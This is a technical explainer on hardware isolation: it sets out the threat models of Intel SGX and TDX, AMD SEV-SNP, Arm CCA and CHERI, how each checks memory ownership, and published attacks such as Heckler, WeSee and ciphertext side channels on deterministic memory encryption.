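# Hardware enclaves and capability architectures: isolating computation from its host with Intel SGX, confidential virtual machines and CHERI

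## Threat models: who is trusted when code runs on someone else's machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor shields from the rest of the machine's software, including the operating system. Intel SGX, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA all create TEEs, and NVIDIA builds a comparable mode into its data-centre graphics processors. A capability architecture instead limits each piece of code to the memory that other code has given it access to, so that a fault in one part of a program does not expose the rest. CHERI is the best-known example.

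Interest in TEEs comes mostly from cloud computing, where customers run programs on machines they do not own. The host, meaning the machine and its privileged software, can normally read whatever those programs hold. Cloud providers can therefore access all the data they process, and the purpose of a TEE is to keep even the provider from reading that data (Wilke, 2025). According to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), first published by Intel in 2021, most hardware owners would like to tell customers "we'll host your workloads, but you don't have to trust us". How far the hardware can support that claim depends on which attacker the customer has in mind.

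### Why the host can read everything

A processor runs software at several privilege levels. Applications run at the lowest level. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a higher level and can use instructions that applications cannot, including those that control access to memory. An administrator with "root" rights can usually load code into the kernel, so for an attacker, root access is nearly equivalent to kernel access. Cloud servers add another layer, the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines (VMs) and shares the hardware among them. Each VM, or guest, runs its own operating system as if it had a computer to itself.

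According to lecture slides from Temple University, privilege levels protect the operating system from applications, and applications from each other, until a malicious application exploits a flaw and gains full privileges. The levels do not protect an application from privileged code.

The kernel can access any program's memory because it writes the page tables, which the processor uses to translate a program's virtual addresses into physical ones. The tables record the physical location of each page, a block of memory that is typically 4 kilobytes. The kernel keeps two programs apart by pointing their tables at different physical pages, but it can also point a table of its own at either program's pages.

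Memory addresses in a VM go through two translations. The guest's own tables turn a virtual address into what the guest treats as a physical one, and a second set of tables, controlled by the hypervisor, turns that into the real location. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the firm Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), describes how a malicious hypervisor could use the second step to move a guest's page elsewhere, map two guest pages to the same memory, or bring back a page's old contents. Encryption alone stops none of these attacks, because they change which encrypted data the guest receives without altering the data itself.

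The hypervisor can read a conventional VM's registers as well as its memory. Registers are small stores that hold the values in use at a given instant, and the processor saves their contents where the hypervisor has access whenever the VM pauses. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and divided networks. Asad and colleagues call these controls administrative because they restrain employees without changing the machine's design.

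DRAM, the main memory, sits on modules outside the processor and connects to it through wires called the memory bus. Caches are small, fast memories on the processor chip that keep copies of recently used data. Intel (2026), a technical paper on memory protection, describes an encryption engine between the caches and DRAM. Data is encrypted on the bus and in DRAM but unencrypted in the caches, where separate access checks have to protect it. Programs also share caches, and one program can sometimes learn about another by timing its own memory accesses.

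### Two directions of protection

A TEE treats the host as untrusted. SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single process, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a confidential VM, which contains a whole guest operating system. The choice affects the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must all work correctly for the protection to hold. An enclave can have a small TCB, but the application must be split in two. A confidential VM runs existing software almost unchanged, but its TCB includes the guest kernel and any bugs in it.

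Those bugs remain dangerous because, as Asad and colleagues stress, SEV-SNP protects the environment and not the program in it. An attacker who can send malicious input to a flawed guest kernel can exploit it as on any other machine and get inside the guest, even though the access checks still keep the host out.

Capability architectures such as CHERI limit the damage when part of a program is compromised. A capability is a pointer (a stored memory address) that also carries bounds and permissions, which the hardware enforces. Software cannot forge capabilities. Programmers can use them to divide a program into compartments, each able to reach only the memory and functions it has been given. For example, if a malicious image takes over the decoder in a program that displays pictures from the internet, the attacker gets the decoder's memory and little else. But some software, normally the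 kernel or hypervisor, has to hand out the first capabilities. CHERI therefore does not keep a cloud customer's data secret from a hostile cloud operator, and was not designed to.

### Four attackers

The weakest attacker is a co-tenant, someone who rents another VM or runs another program on the same machine. A co-tenant has no special privileges but shares the caches and other hardware, and may also start TEEs. Intel warns in its SGX developer guide that anyone may load an enclave, including one written to look for weaknesses.

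An attacker with root or hypervisor control of the host is far stronger. This could be the cloud company, a dishonest administrator or a remote intruder. Such an attacker can pause and copy a VM, change the nested page tables, inject interrupts and control the VM's devices. They can also misconfigure the platform or alter the guest's software before it first starts (Powell, 2022, *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*). A customer can detect altered software through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code the TEE was started with.

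A host with brief physical access has all of these powers and can also open the case. In minutes or hours, the attacker might remove memory modules and read them elsewhere, or fit an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and a memory module that monitors or alters the traffic. This attacker can't cut open the chip itself, which requires a laboratory.

The last attacker is a compromised chip vendor. An insider or intruder might subvert the processor's design, its firmware or the vendor's signing keys, or a government might order the vendor to do so. Customers would have few ways to notice, because the same vendor supplies the evidence that a TEE is genuine.

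### What the vendors claim

Intel's claims about SGX's protection against physical attacks have become narrower. *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, the paper that set out SGX, said the processor would encrypt and integrity-protect enclave data on its way to memory, so that nobody could use memory probes to view, modify or replay it. Replaying data means replacing the latest value with an old one. The guarantee against this, known as freshness, required a tree of counters that took up memory and slowed programs down. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel removed the tree when it redesigned SGX for large servers. The server version offers no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks, and it keeps data secret only from an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, not from one who watches it change.

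TDX followed a similar course. Intel's white paper on it describes added defence against several active attacks on the memory interface, but not against replay. The more guarded April 2026 paper rates secrecy against physical attackers as "partial" and protection against replay as absent. It also rates protection against tampering as "partial", but only in an optional mode that stores a cryptographic check value with each small block of memory.

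AMD (2020) explains that the first two versions of its confidential VM technology, SEV and SEV-ES, assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might have bugs but was not trying to attack its guests. SEV-SNP assumes a malicious hypervisor that may be working with other guests and devices. Slides from Arm (2022) describe a similar threat model for Arm CCA and state that protecting against physical probing and replay of DRAM requires additional hardware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of third-party notes on NVIDIA's graphics processors, lists the hypervisor, the root administrator and snooping on the PCIe link to the rest of the machine among the threats covered. It lists probing of on-package memory among those excluded.

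In the table, "yes" means that the design is supposed to prevent the attacker from directly reading or altering protected data.

| Technology | Co-tenant | Host with root or hypervisor control | Host with brief physical access | Compromised chip vendor | Claim from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, original design | Yes | Yes | Yes, including replay | No | McKeen and colleagues |
| SGX on large servers | Yes | Yes | Secrecy only, if the attacker sees the encrypted data once | No | Johnson and colleagues |
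| TDX | Yes | Yes | Partial secrecy; partial integrity in one mode; no replay protection | No | Intel |
| SEV and SEV-ES | Yes, for reading | Partly; assumes no hostile intent | Removed memory modules, yes; live bus attacks, no | No | AMD |
| SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Removed memory modules, yes; live bus attacks, no | No | AMD |
| Arm CCA | Yes | Yes | Not without additional hardware | No | Arm |
| NVIDIA GPU mode | Implied by the host claim | Yes | PCIe traffic, yes; on-package memory, no | No | *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* |

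The vendor column is the same for every design because each needs a starting point for trust. AMD treats its own chip and the security processor on it as fully trusted. Intel's list of trusted components for TDX includes the processor, several pieces of Intel-signed code and an enclave that signs attestations. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That is often an improvement, but it doesn't help a customer who is worried about the vendor's own government.

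### What the claims leave out

None of these designs guarantees that a protected program will run. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always take back the machine from a guest, but it does not guarantee the guest any running time, because a malicious hypervisor can decline to schedule it. Intel states that protecting a TDX guest from denial of service by the hypervisor is not an objective, and it is hard to see how it could be, since whoever controls the hypervisor also controls the power switch. A shutdown is mostly an inconvenience for a program that guards a secret, but it defeats the purpose of a program that must raise an alarm.

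Side channels are a more awkward exclusion. They leak information through timing, memory-access patterns, power use or other by-products of computing. Intel's SGX guide says that SGX has no explicit protection against them and that the enclave's developer must deal with them. It adds that an attacker with access to the platform can see which pages an enclave uses. AMD's 2020 paper gives similar advice for code that handles secrets. It also excludes fingerprinting, in which the host works out what software a VM is running.

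Both companies have held to this position. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google who reported that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from confidential VMs. Intel says software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack by following Intel's programming guidance. In *SNPeek*, AMD classes another team's side-channel techniques as known and out of scope, but points to features in its newer Zen 5 processors that address some of them. A security review of TDX 1.5 published by Google also excluded leaks of memory-access patterns.

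This exclusion limits the table more than it might appear to. The host schedules the guest, controls its interrupts and manages much of its memory, so no other software attacker is better placed to watch for leaks. A "yes" in the host column therefore depends partly on how carefully the guest's code was written.

Physical attacks are the third common exclusion. Both vendors had to restate it in October 2025, after researchers used interposers to attack current server processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP had never covered such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, left Intel's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. What vendors defend against can still change a little. Asad and colleagues report that, in response to an attack called BadRAM,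 current AMD firmware checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory.

### One company in two roles

Most cloud companies both run the hypervisor and own the building it runs in. Asad and colleagues point out that the SEV-SNP threat model therefore treats the same company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but trusted when it looks after the hardware.

Separating remote attackers from those with physical access makes some sense. An intruder who seizes the hypervisor over the internet cannot touch the servers, and a company may give remote administration and access to the server room to different people. The model fits well if the customer is worried about a hacked provider or a rogue administrator working remotely. It fits much less well if the customer is worried about the company itself, or a government able to compel it, because remote administrators can then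 get help from staff with physical access, and the promise that customers "don't have to trust us" no longer holds.

The customer also cannot verify the building's physical security cryptographically. Intel (2025) advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they rely on, and says that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. Such a certificate does not show who has physical access to a machine, so customers must still rely on contracts, inspections and reputation for that.

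### From TrustZone to CHERI

Arm's TrustZone, introduced in the early 2000s, divides a processor into a normal world and a secure one. The secure world typically belongs to the device's maker and suits a few fixed services. Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, points out that it cannot accommodate many customers who distrust each other and the host.

SGX let any application developer create a protected region. Intel engineers described the design in 2013, and the first SGX processors appeared in 2015. *SecScale* (2024) reports that overhead limited enclaves to 128–256 megabytes. Intel dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation consumer processors. The server version scales to 512 gigabytes but gives up protection against physical replay.

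AMD chose to protect whole virtual machines. It introduced SEV in 2016 to encrypt their memory, added register encryption with SEV-ES in 2017, and in January 2020 described SEV-SNP, which protects memory integrity against a hostile hypervisor. Intel took the same approach with TDX, available from its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors onward. Arm announced CCA in 2021. The hypervisor can still create, schedule and destroy CCA's protected VMs, called Realms, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Making It Easier to Build Platforms That Support Confidential Computing* explains.

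CHERI has separate origins. SRI International and the University of Cambridge began the project in 2010, drawing on capability computers from earlier decades. They aimed to contain the damage from memory errors in languages such as C and to make it practical to divide large programs into compartments.

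## How the processor refuses the host access to protected memory

A cloud company that runs TEEs on a machine still has to move its memory pages between customers, pause one VM to run another and reclaim memory when a customer leaves. SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX therefore let the host choose which physical pages a protected program gets, and then check the choice. In each design, the processor or its trusted firmware keeps a record of who owns each page. The host cannot freely edit this record, and an access that conflicts with it fails.

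### SGX: a reserved pool and a map of owners

Early in start-up, the host reserves one continuous block of physical memory for SGX by writing the block's address range into two processor registers. After that, when software outside an enclave tries to access the block, the processor ignores writes and returns a fixed value for reads instead of the real contents. It also rejects attempts by devices to access the block directly.

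Most of the block is a pool of 4-kilobyte pages for enclaves. A table called the Enclave Page Cache Map has one entry for each page. Each entry records whether the page is in use, which enclave owns it, the single virtual address at which that enclave may use it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it.

The kernel builds an enclave with special instructions that also update the map. ECREATE turns a free page into a control page, which holds the enclave's range of virtual addresses and other settings. EADD copies a page of code or data from ordinary memory into a page of the pool and fills in that page's map entry. It fails if the pool page already has an owner. EEXTEND adds the contents to the enclave's measurement. EINIT completes the enclave, and in the original design the kernel can add nothing afterwards. The host can read everything loaded this way because it starts out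 in ordinary memory, so developers should leave secrets out of the initial image and send them in later.

According to Intel's overview of the enclave life cycle, only privileged software can carry out these building steps, while ordinary applications use the instructions that enter and leave an enclave. EENTER switches a processor core into enclave mode and jumps to an entry point that the developer fixed in advance, so a malicious application cannot skip a password check by jumping into the middle of a function. Enclave code runs with only the privileges of an ordinary application, which protects the host from malicious enclaves. When the code finishes, it calls EEXIT, which leaves most registers unchanged, so the developer has to erase any secrets from them first.

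When an interrupt stops an enclave, the enclave can't clear its registers first, so the processor does. It saves their contents in the enclave's own protected pages and overwrites the registers with preset values before starting the kernel's interrupt handler. The kernel can detect that the enclave stopped but can't read the data that was in its registers. Later the application executes ERESUME, and the processor restores the saved registers.

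SGX checks the map when the processor translates an address and is about to store the result in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent translations. Later accesses reuse the stored result at full speed, without another check. This is safe only if the processor removes old translations in time, so a core clears them from its TLB whenever it leaves an enclave. When the pool is full, the kernel can move enclave pages to disk, but only after every core has dropped its translations for them. The processor encrypts each of these pages and keeps a version number for it so that the kernel cannot later bring back an older copy.

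### SEV-SNP: a second opinion on the hypervisor's tables

SEV-SNP has no fixed pool of protected memory, and the hypervisor can give a guest almost any page in the machine. The hypervisor also controls the second step of address translation, from guest addresses (which the guest treats as physical) to real physical addresses. AMD added the Reverse Map Table to check that step.

The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, so it takes up about 0.4 percent of that memory, or 4 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte. Each entry records the page's owner, the guest address where the page belongs, and whether the guest has accepted the page.

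To fill in an entry, the hypervisor runs an instruction called RMPUPDATE, which assigns the page to a guest at a particular address, and the guest then runs PVALIDATE to accept it. RMPUPDATE always clears the acceptance mark. Asad and colleagues explain that otherwise a hypervisor could wait for the guest to accept a page, then move it to another guest address without the guest's knowledge and leave the mark in place.

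The processor checks the table whenever a guest uses its private memory or the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page. A similar check covers devices. The hypervisor can still read a guest's pages, because AMD relied on encryption to make the data useless to it. SGX and TDX block reads as well as writes, a difference that matters a great deal for attacks on encrypted memory.

When a guest pauses, SEV-SNP encrypts its registers with the guest's key and stores them in a save area that the Reverse Map Table marks as off limits to the hypervisor. According to AMD's *SEV SNP Confidential Guest Services with SVSM* (2022), the launch measurement covers the guest's initial register values, and the processor checks the save area's integrity each time the guest resumes.

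This creates a practical problem. A conventional hypervisor does many small jobs for its guests, and it finds out what they want by reading their registers. SEV-SNP replaces this with an explicit request. Suppose a program in the guest runs CPUID, an instruction that asks which features the processor has:

1. The processor raises an exception inside the guest, called #VC, instead of handing control to the hypervisor.
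2. The guest kernel's #VC handler works out what the instruction needs and copies only those values to a page it shares with the hypervisor.
3. The handler calls the hypervisor, which writes its answer to the same page.
4. The handler compares the answer with a list of expected values that formed part of the guest's launch image. If they differ, it treats the mismatch as fatal.

SEV-SNP can also divide a guest into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. Each Reverse Map Table entry holds separate read, write and execute permissions for each level, and a level can grant permissions only to less privileged levels. A small trusted program at level 0 can therefore hold keys that even the guest's kernel, running at level 2, cannot read. The same program can handle SEV-SNP's special instructions for an older operating system that was not written to use them. Many guests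 run their kernel at level 0 instead because it is simpler, but a kernel bug can then expose everything in the guest.

### TDX and Arm CCA: trusted software in between

Intel TDX instead moves the sensitive tables out of the hypervisor's control. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. The module runs in a separate processor mode, Secure-Arbitration Mode, and occupies a range of memory that the hypervisor cannot access. An Intel-signed loader checks the module's signature and hash before installing it.

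Each confidential VM has two sets of second-step translation tables. The hypervisor controls the set for pages that the guest has chosen to share, such as network buffers. The module controls the set for private pages; Intel calls these tables the secure page tables. To add a private page, the hypervisor selects a physical page and asks the module to map it. The module checks its own ownership table to confirm that no other VM is using the page, then maps it. If the guest is already running, it must accept the page before using it.

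As another barrier, the memory controller keeps one extra bit for each 64-byte block to show whether the block belongs to TDX. Software outside the protected mode gets only zeros when it reads a TDX block. It can still write to the block, but the write clears the bit. The next time the guest reads the block, the processor detects the change, and the module shuts the guest down. The large-server version of SGX has a similar bit (Wilke, 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*). If an enclave reads a block whose bit has been cleared, the processor stops and disables SGX.

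When a guest pauses, control passes to the module first. The module saves the registers in encrypted memory and controls what the hypervisor can see. Requests for services work much as they do on SEV-SNP. The module raises an exception in the guest, the guest's handler selects the values to reveal, and the module passes them to the hypervisor.

The module is a large piece of trusted software, and Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can call its functions in any order and with invalid inputs. Intel publishes the source code, but customers have to trust that the signed version matches it. SEV-SNP also relies on firmware from AMD, but that firmware runs on a small separate processor and takes no part in routine memory accesses.

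Arm CCA adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds, a Realm world for confidential VMs and a Root world for the firmware that controls the rest. A Granule Protection Table records which world owns each physical page. Only the Monitor, which runs in the Root world, can change this table, so a hypervisor in the normal world cannot map a Realm's page for itself. The table does not distinguish one Realm from another, so another piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, keeps Realms separate by controlling their translation tables, as Intel's module does for TDX guests.

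### What happens when the hypervisor swaps a page

Suppose a guest keeps a list of cancelled passwords at guest address A, which the hypervisor has mapped to physical page X. If the hypervisor remapped A to physical page Y, which holds only zeros, the guest would read an empty list and accept the cancelled passwords.

Encryption does not prevent this. If Y is another page belonging to the same guest, the processor encrypted its contents with the same key and decrypts them correctly, so the guest gets readable data from the wrong page. The encrypted form of each block also depends on its physical address, so X's encrypted contents would decrypt to nonsense if copied to Y, but the hypervisor leaves the data where it is.

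An attacker can also steal data this way. Asad and colleagues cite SEVered, an attack on AMD's earlier designs in which a malicious hypervisor remapped the pages that a web server in the guest was sending to visitors. The server then read other parts of the guest's memory, which the processor decrypted as usual, and sent them over the network.

Each newer design stops the swap at a different point. In the SGX column below, the attacker is a kernel that changes an enclave's page tables.

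| Page Y is | SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another page of the same enclave or VM | The map lists a different virtual address, so the access faults | The Reverse Map Table lists a different guest address, so the access faults | The module sees that the page is in use and refuses to map it |
| A page of another enclave or VM | Wrong owner, so the access faults | Wrong owner, so the access faults | The module refuses to map it |
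| An ordinary page | Enclave addresses must lead to the reserved pool, so the access faults | The page has no guest owner, so the access faults | The module must first convert the page, and the guest must then accept it |

On SEV-SNP, a malicious hypervisor can try to replace page X, which the guest has already accepted at address A, with an unused page Y. It can assign Y to the guest at A, which gives Y the right owner and address. But RMPUPDATE clears the acceptance mark, so the guest's next access to A raises a #VC exception. Since the guest has already accepted a page at A, the exception means that the hypervisor has replaced it, and the guest should stop at once. If the guest accepts Y instead, both X and Y have valid entries for A, and the hypervisor can switch between them at any time. SEV-SNP's memory integrity therefore depends partly on the guest's kernel keeping track of what it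 has accepted.

SGX records virtual addresses because an enclave has no trusted kernel, so the processor has to check the combined result of every translation. SEV-SNP records guest addresses because a confidential VM has its own trusted kernel to handle the first step of translation, so the processor only needs to check the second. If malware takes over that kernel, it can remap the guest's applications at will, and neither SEV-SNP nor TDX will prevent this.

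### Believing the host's answers

A protected program still needs files, network connections and the time, most of which come from the host. The page checks cannot verify that what the host provides is true.

An enclave cannot itself make a system call, the request a program makes when it needs something from the kernel. Its code has to leave the enclave, have the surrounding application make the call, and bring back the result. An ordinary program trusts the result, since a hostile kernel could do anything to the program anyway. In an Iago attack, named after the deceiver in *Othello*, a malicious kernel exploits that trust by returning a result that causes the program in the enclave to damage itself.

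In a typical example, a program in an enclave asks the kernel for new memory. The kernel returns an address inside the program's stack, where it keeps its local variables and the addresses its functions will return to. The program treats the area as empty and copies incoming data into it, overwriting those return addresses. The attacker may then control what the program does next. No access check fails, because the enclave is writing to its own memory.

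Developers can defend against this by having the enclave check each result. A buffer that should be outside the enclave must be outside it, and a read call for 100 bytes must not return a length of 200. The enclave cannot easily check whether a file is the latest version or whether the kernel has really sent a message.

Confidential VMs avoid the original form of the attack, because the guest's own kernel handles system calls. But that kernel depends on the hypervisor. Cheng and colleagues list the inputs that a malicious host can manipulate, including the tables describing the machine's hardware, device registers, data from emulated devices, sources of randomness and the clock. When kernel developers wrote most of the code that handles these inputs, they assumed that the hardware was trustworthy. A network card driver, for instance, might use the length the card reports without checking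 it.

Linux guests on TDX allow only drivers that developers have hardened against hostile input. Asad and colleagues advise guests to copy each of the hypervisor's answers from the shared page into private memory before checking it, since the hypervisor could otherwise change the value between the check and its use. The guest cannot know in advance what a disk or network should return, so they recommend encrypting that data in software. Recent AMD processors provide a clock that the hypervisor cannot skew.

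Wilke reports that a malicious host could make LUKS2, Linux's usual disk encryption system, use a decryption routine that leaks the key through the processor's cache. LUKS2 protects a stolen disk well enough, but it was not designed for a computer in which the attacker might control the disk.

### Heckler and WeSee

A hypervisor can attack a guest more directly through interrupts. A guest needs them to learn that a timer has expired or a packet has arrived, and the hypervisor normally delivers them. The guest's kernel runs a different handler for each interrupt number. In April 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich disclosed two attacks in which a hypervisor sends interrupts it should never send, as SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reported.

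*Heckler* (2024) found that SEV-SNP and TDX both let the hypervisor inject interrupt 0x80, which older 32-bit Linux programs use to make system calls. The kernel's handler reads the number of the requested service from a register, carries out the request, and puts the result in the same register. The interrupted program, which never made the request, then resumes with a changed value in that register. If the register held the outcome of a password check, a failed login can become a successful one. The ETH researchers used this to bypass the passwords of OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, and of sudo, which gives users administrator rights.

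Heckler requires control of the hypervisor, a guest with the vulnerable handler and good timing. The guest's own kernel makes the change, so the attacker does not need to break the encryption or get past any page check. Earlier attacks used interrupts to pause a guest and watch for side effects, whereas Heckler uses the handler to alter the guest's state.

Another form of Heckler uses interrupts that normally report a program's own errors, such as division by zero. Linux passes these on to the program as signals, and some programs respond by running code that changes their data. TDX resists this version because Intel's hardware stops the hypervisor from injecting the low-numbered interrupts, which include most of those that report errors.

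WeSee targets #VC, the exception that starts a request to the hypervisor on SEV-SNP. The #VC handler copies register values to the shared page and writes the hypervisor's returned values back into registers. By injecting a false #VC, a hypervisor can make the handler do this when the guest has made no request. CyberInsider (2024) reports that WeSee can leak data and run unauthorised code. The attack is specific to AMD because Intel blocks a range of exceptions that includes the TDX equivalent.

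The first fixes were in software. For TDX, Linux developers added a check for whether interrupt 0x80 came from outside the guest. For SEV-SNP, the researchers' website, Ahoi Attacks, advised users to turn off Linux's support for 32-bit programs. This removed the vulnerable handler but not the problem with signals, which conference slides for *Heckler* still listed as unfixed on SEV-SNP in August 2024. SC Media's *Novel Ahoi attacks could compromise confidential VMs* reported that AMD considered the flaw to be in Linux's support for SEV-SNP, and that Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon's were unaffected.

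AMD had some reason for that view, since SEV-SNP already included two optional defences. Restricted injection lets the hypervisor send only a single "doorbell" signal, after which the guest looks up what happened and decides how to respond. Alternate injection allows only code at the guest's highest privilege level to inject interrupts into the levels below. But when the researchers disclosed their attacks, no software supported either defence, so customers could not use them.

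Newer AMD processors have a stronger option, Secure AVIC. The guest lists the interrupts it will accept, and the hardware discards the rest. Asad and colleagues link this feature partly to attacks on #VC. It is optional, and the attestation report does not directly show whether it is on, so a customer has to make sure the guest's software enables it. The hypervisor can still choose when to deliver a permitted interrupt, which remains useful for side-channel attacks.

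Enclaves are less exposed to this kind of attack because SGX has no interrupt handlers inside the enclave. Every interrupt makes the processor leave the enclave and give control to the host. However, some enclave software imitates handlers by letting the host re-enter the enclave and report an event, and that software has to allow for false reports.

### Choosing between an enclave and a confidential VM

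Enclaves and confidential VMs differ greatly in the size of their trusted computing base (TCB). A developer can put a signing key and a few thousand lines of code in an enclave and leave the operating system, the network software and most of the application outside. The Linux kernel in a confidential VM has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one guest uses only a fraction of them, but nobody can audit that fraction as thoroughly as a small enclave. TDX adds the TDX module and its loaders to the trusted software, and also depends on SGX because an Intel enclave signs its attestations.

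Enclaves take more work to develop. Programmers have to decide which parts of the program need protection, separate them from the rest, and design an interface that stays secure when the caller is hostile. Enclave code cannot use kernel privileges, and early versions of SGX also gave enclaves little memory. This work and these limits may be reasonable for a service that signs documents, but they are much harder to manage for a large database.

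As a compromise, library operating systems put a reduced set of operating system functions inside the enclave so that existing programs can run unchanged. Cheng and colleagues mention Graphene and Haven as examples. The added code enlarges the TCB, which undermines part of the reason for using an enclave. The library also has to check what the host returns, so a missed check affects every application that runs on it.

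A confidential VM can run applications unchanged. Most of the work is in the guest's kernel, which needs handlers for requests to the hypervisor, shared buffers for devices and hardened drivers. Once Linux has these, every customer can use them. Cloud companies already sell VMs, which helps to explain why, as Wilke observes, recent development has favoured SEV and TDX.

A program's size also affects how well it can resist side channels. The usual defence is to write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Wilke considers this feasible for a small application or a cryptographic library but not for all the software in a VM.

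## Memory encryption and attacks on the memory bus

The ownership checks apply only to requests that go through the processor, so someone who attaches a device to the wires between the processor and its memory modules can bypass them. Encryption is then the only protection left. Wilke describes access restrictions as the defense against hostile software and memory encryption as the defense against physical attacks. However, encryption stops only some physical attacks, because most server processors provide only some of the three guarantees that memory encryption can offer.

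Confidentiality means that someone who sees the encrypted data, called ciphertext, can't learn its contents. Integrity means that the processor notices if someone has altered the data. Freshness means that the processor gets back the latest value it wrote. Freshness is the easiest to overlook, because an old copy of the data can still be confidential and unaltered.

### A tree of counters

The first SGX processors gave all three guarantees. Their Memory Encryption Engine kept a counter for each 64-byte block of protected memory and increased it with each write. The counter and the block's address went into the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. The engine also stored a check value, computed from the data and the counter with a secret key. If an attacker changed the block, the check value no longer matched.

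The chip could not hold all the counters, so the engine stored most of them in ordinary memory, where an attacker could try to reset them to earlier values. It therefore protected each group of counters with a check value that depended on another counter one level up, and repeated this until the top level was small enough to stay inside the processor. To restore an old block, an attacker would also have to restore its old counter, the counter above that, and so on up to a counter that no device on the memory bus can reach.

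This tree added more overhead as protected memory grew. Johnson and colleagues considered two ways to extend it. Intel could store more top-level counters on the chip, which would increase protected memory only in proportion to that storage, or it could add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies protected memory by eight. According to the poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel wanted to expand protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. That would take four more levels, and a single memory read could then require an extra fetch at each of them.

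Customers had also begun to run whole applications inside enclaves, which Intel had expected to need little memory. Johnson and colleagues cite many studies in which programs that used a lot of SGX memory slowed down, mainly because fetching the tree used up memory bandwidth. Caching recovered only part of the loss. Without the tree, the only remaining slowdown was a small encryption delay on each memory operation.

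Intel did keep all three guarantees for the wires that link the two processors in a two-processor server, which are also exposed. Counters add little overhead there because the two ends only have to number their messages in order, whereas memory needs a separate counter for every block for as long as the block is in use.

Removing the tree also weakened SGX against software attacks. The old engine could detect changes made through an alias, a second address that leads to the same physical memory. The processor checks addresses, so an attacker could reach protected memory through an alias that is not marked as protected. Intel used the ownership bit stored with each block to deal with aliases from outside the protected region. Johnson and colleagues say that no hardware could detect aliasing between two addresses inside the region while the machine was running. Trusted firmware instead looks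 for such aliases once, during start-up.

### AES-XTS and its repetitions

Server versions of SGX, and TDX after them, encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a method that engineers originally designed for disks. AES is a standard cipher that turns 16 bytes of data into 16 bytes of ciphertext under a secret key. Used alone, it would turn equal blocks into equal ciphertext everywhere in memory, and patterns in the data would show through. XTS prevents this by mixing in a value called a tweak, which depends on the address. For the block at position *j* in the unit of memory at address *A*, the standard form is:

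T = AES(K₂, A) ⊗ αʲ

C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the original data, C the ciphertext and T the tweak. K₁ and K₂ are secret keys. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise exclusive-or, and ⊗ is a form of multiplication on 128-bit values. Multiplying by powers of the constant α gives neighbouring blocks different tweaks. To decrypt, the processor computes the same T and reverses the steps. AMD's memory encryption follows the same pattern, with a tweak that depends on the address.

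Nothing in these formulas changes over time. This keeps overhead low, because there is no counter to store or fetch, but it also makes the encryption deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the keys change.

Suppose a payment program writes the result of each check to one fixed address. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened.

| Write | Value | Ciphertext with AES-XTS | Ciphertext with a counter |
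|---|---|---|---|
| First | Refused | 9c41 | 52e0 |
| Second | Approved | 07be | c81d |
| Third | Refused | 9c41 | 3fa6 |

An observer can see that the first and third results were the same. If the observer submits a payment that is certain to fail and sees 9c41, that value must mean "refused". A successful payment reveals the ciphertext for the other result. The observer can then read every later result at that address without knowing either key.

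An attacker who can also write to memory could put 07be back at the same address after the third check. The processor would decrypt it to "approved" without detecting the replacement. With the original SGX engine, the old ciphertext would fail its integrity check because the counter had since changed.

A dictionary works only when the attacker can guess the possible values. A 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to list, so a dictionary can't reveal a random key that fills a block. But programs often process a key a few bits at a time, and those intermediate values may have only a handful of possibilities. An attacker also can't choose what a made-up ciphertext will decrypt to. The result is 16 bytes of noise, which is sometimes enough for an attack.

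### Ciphertext without a soldering iron

Attackers first exploited SEV's deterministic memory encryption entirely in software. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could copy a guest's encrypted pages, pause the guest at any time and copy the pages again.

These attacks defeated code written to resist side channels. Cryptographic programs often have to swap two numbers only if a secret bit is 1. If the program skips the swap when the bit is 0, its running time reveals the bit. Constant-time code therefore writes both numbers back in either case, so the timing and the addresses stay the same. But when the bit is 0, the program writes the same values to the same places, so the ciphertext does not change, whereas it usually changes when the bit is 1. By comparing the ciphertext before and after each step, the hypervisor can recover the key bit by bit.

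AMD's 2022 guidance for programmers includes mixing a fresh random value into each sensitive write so that equal data no longer produces equal ciphertext. This means changing every piece of code that handles secrets, which is hard to do across a whole virtual machine. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a hardware defense, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from seeing a guest's encrypted memory, as SGX and TDX already did. Chuang and colleagues point out that ciphertext hiding does not protect against an attacker connected to the memory bus.

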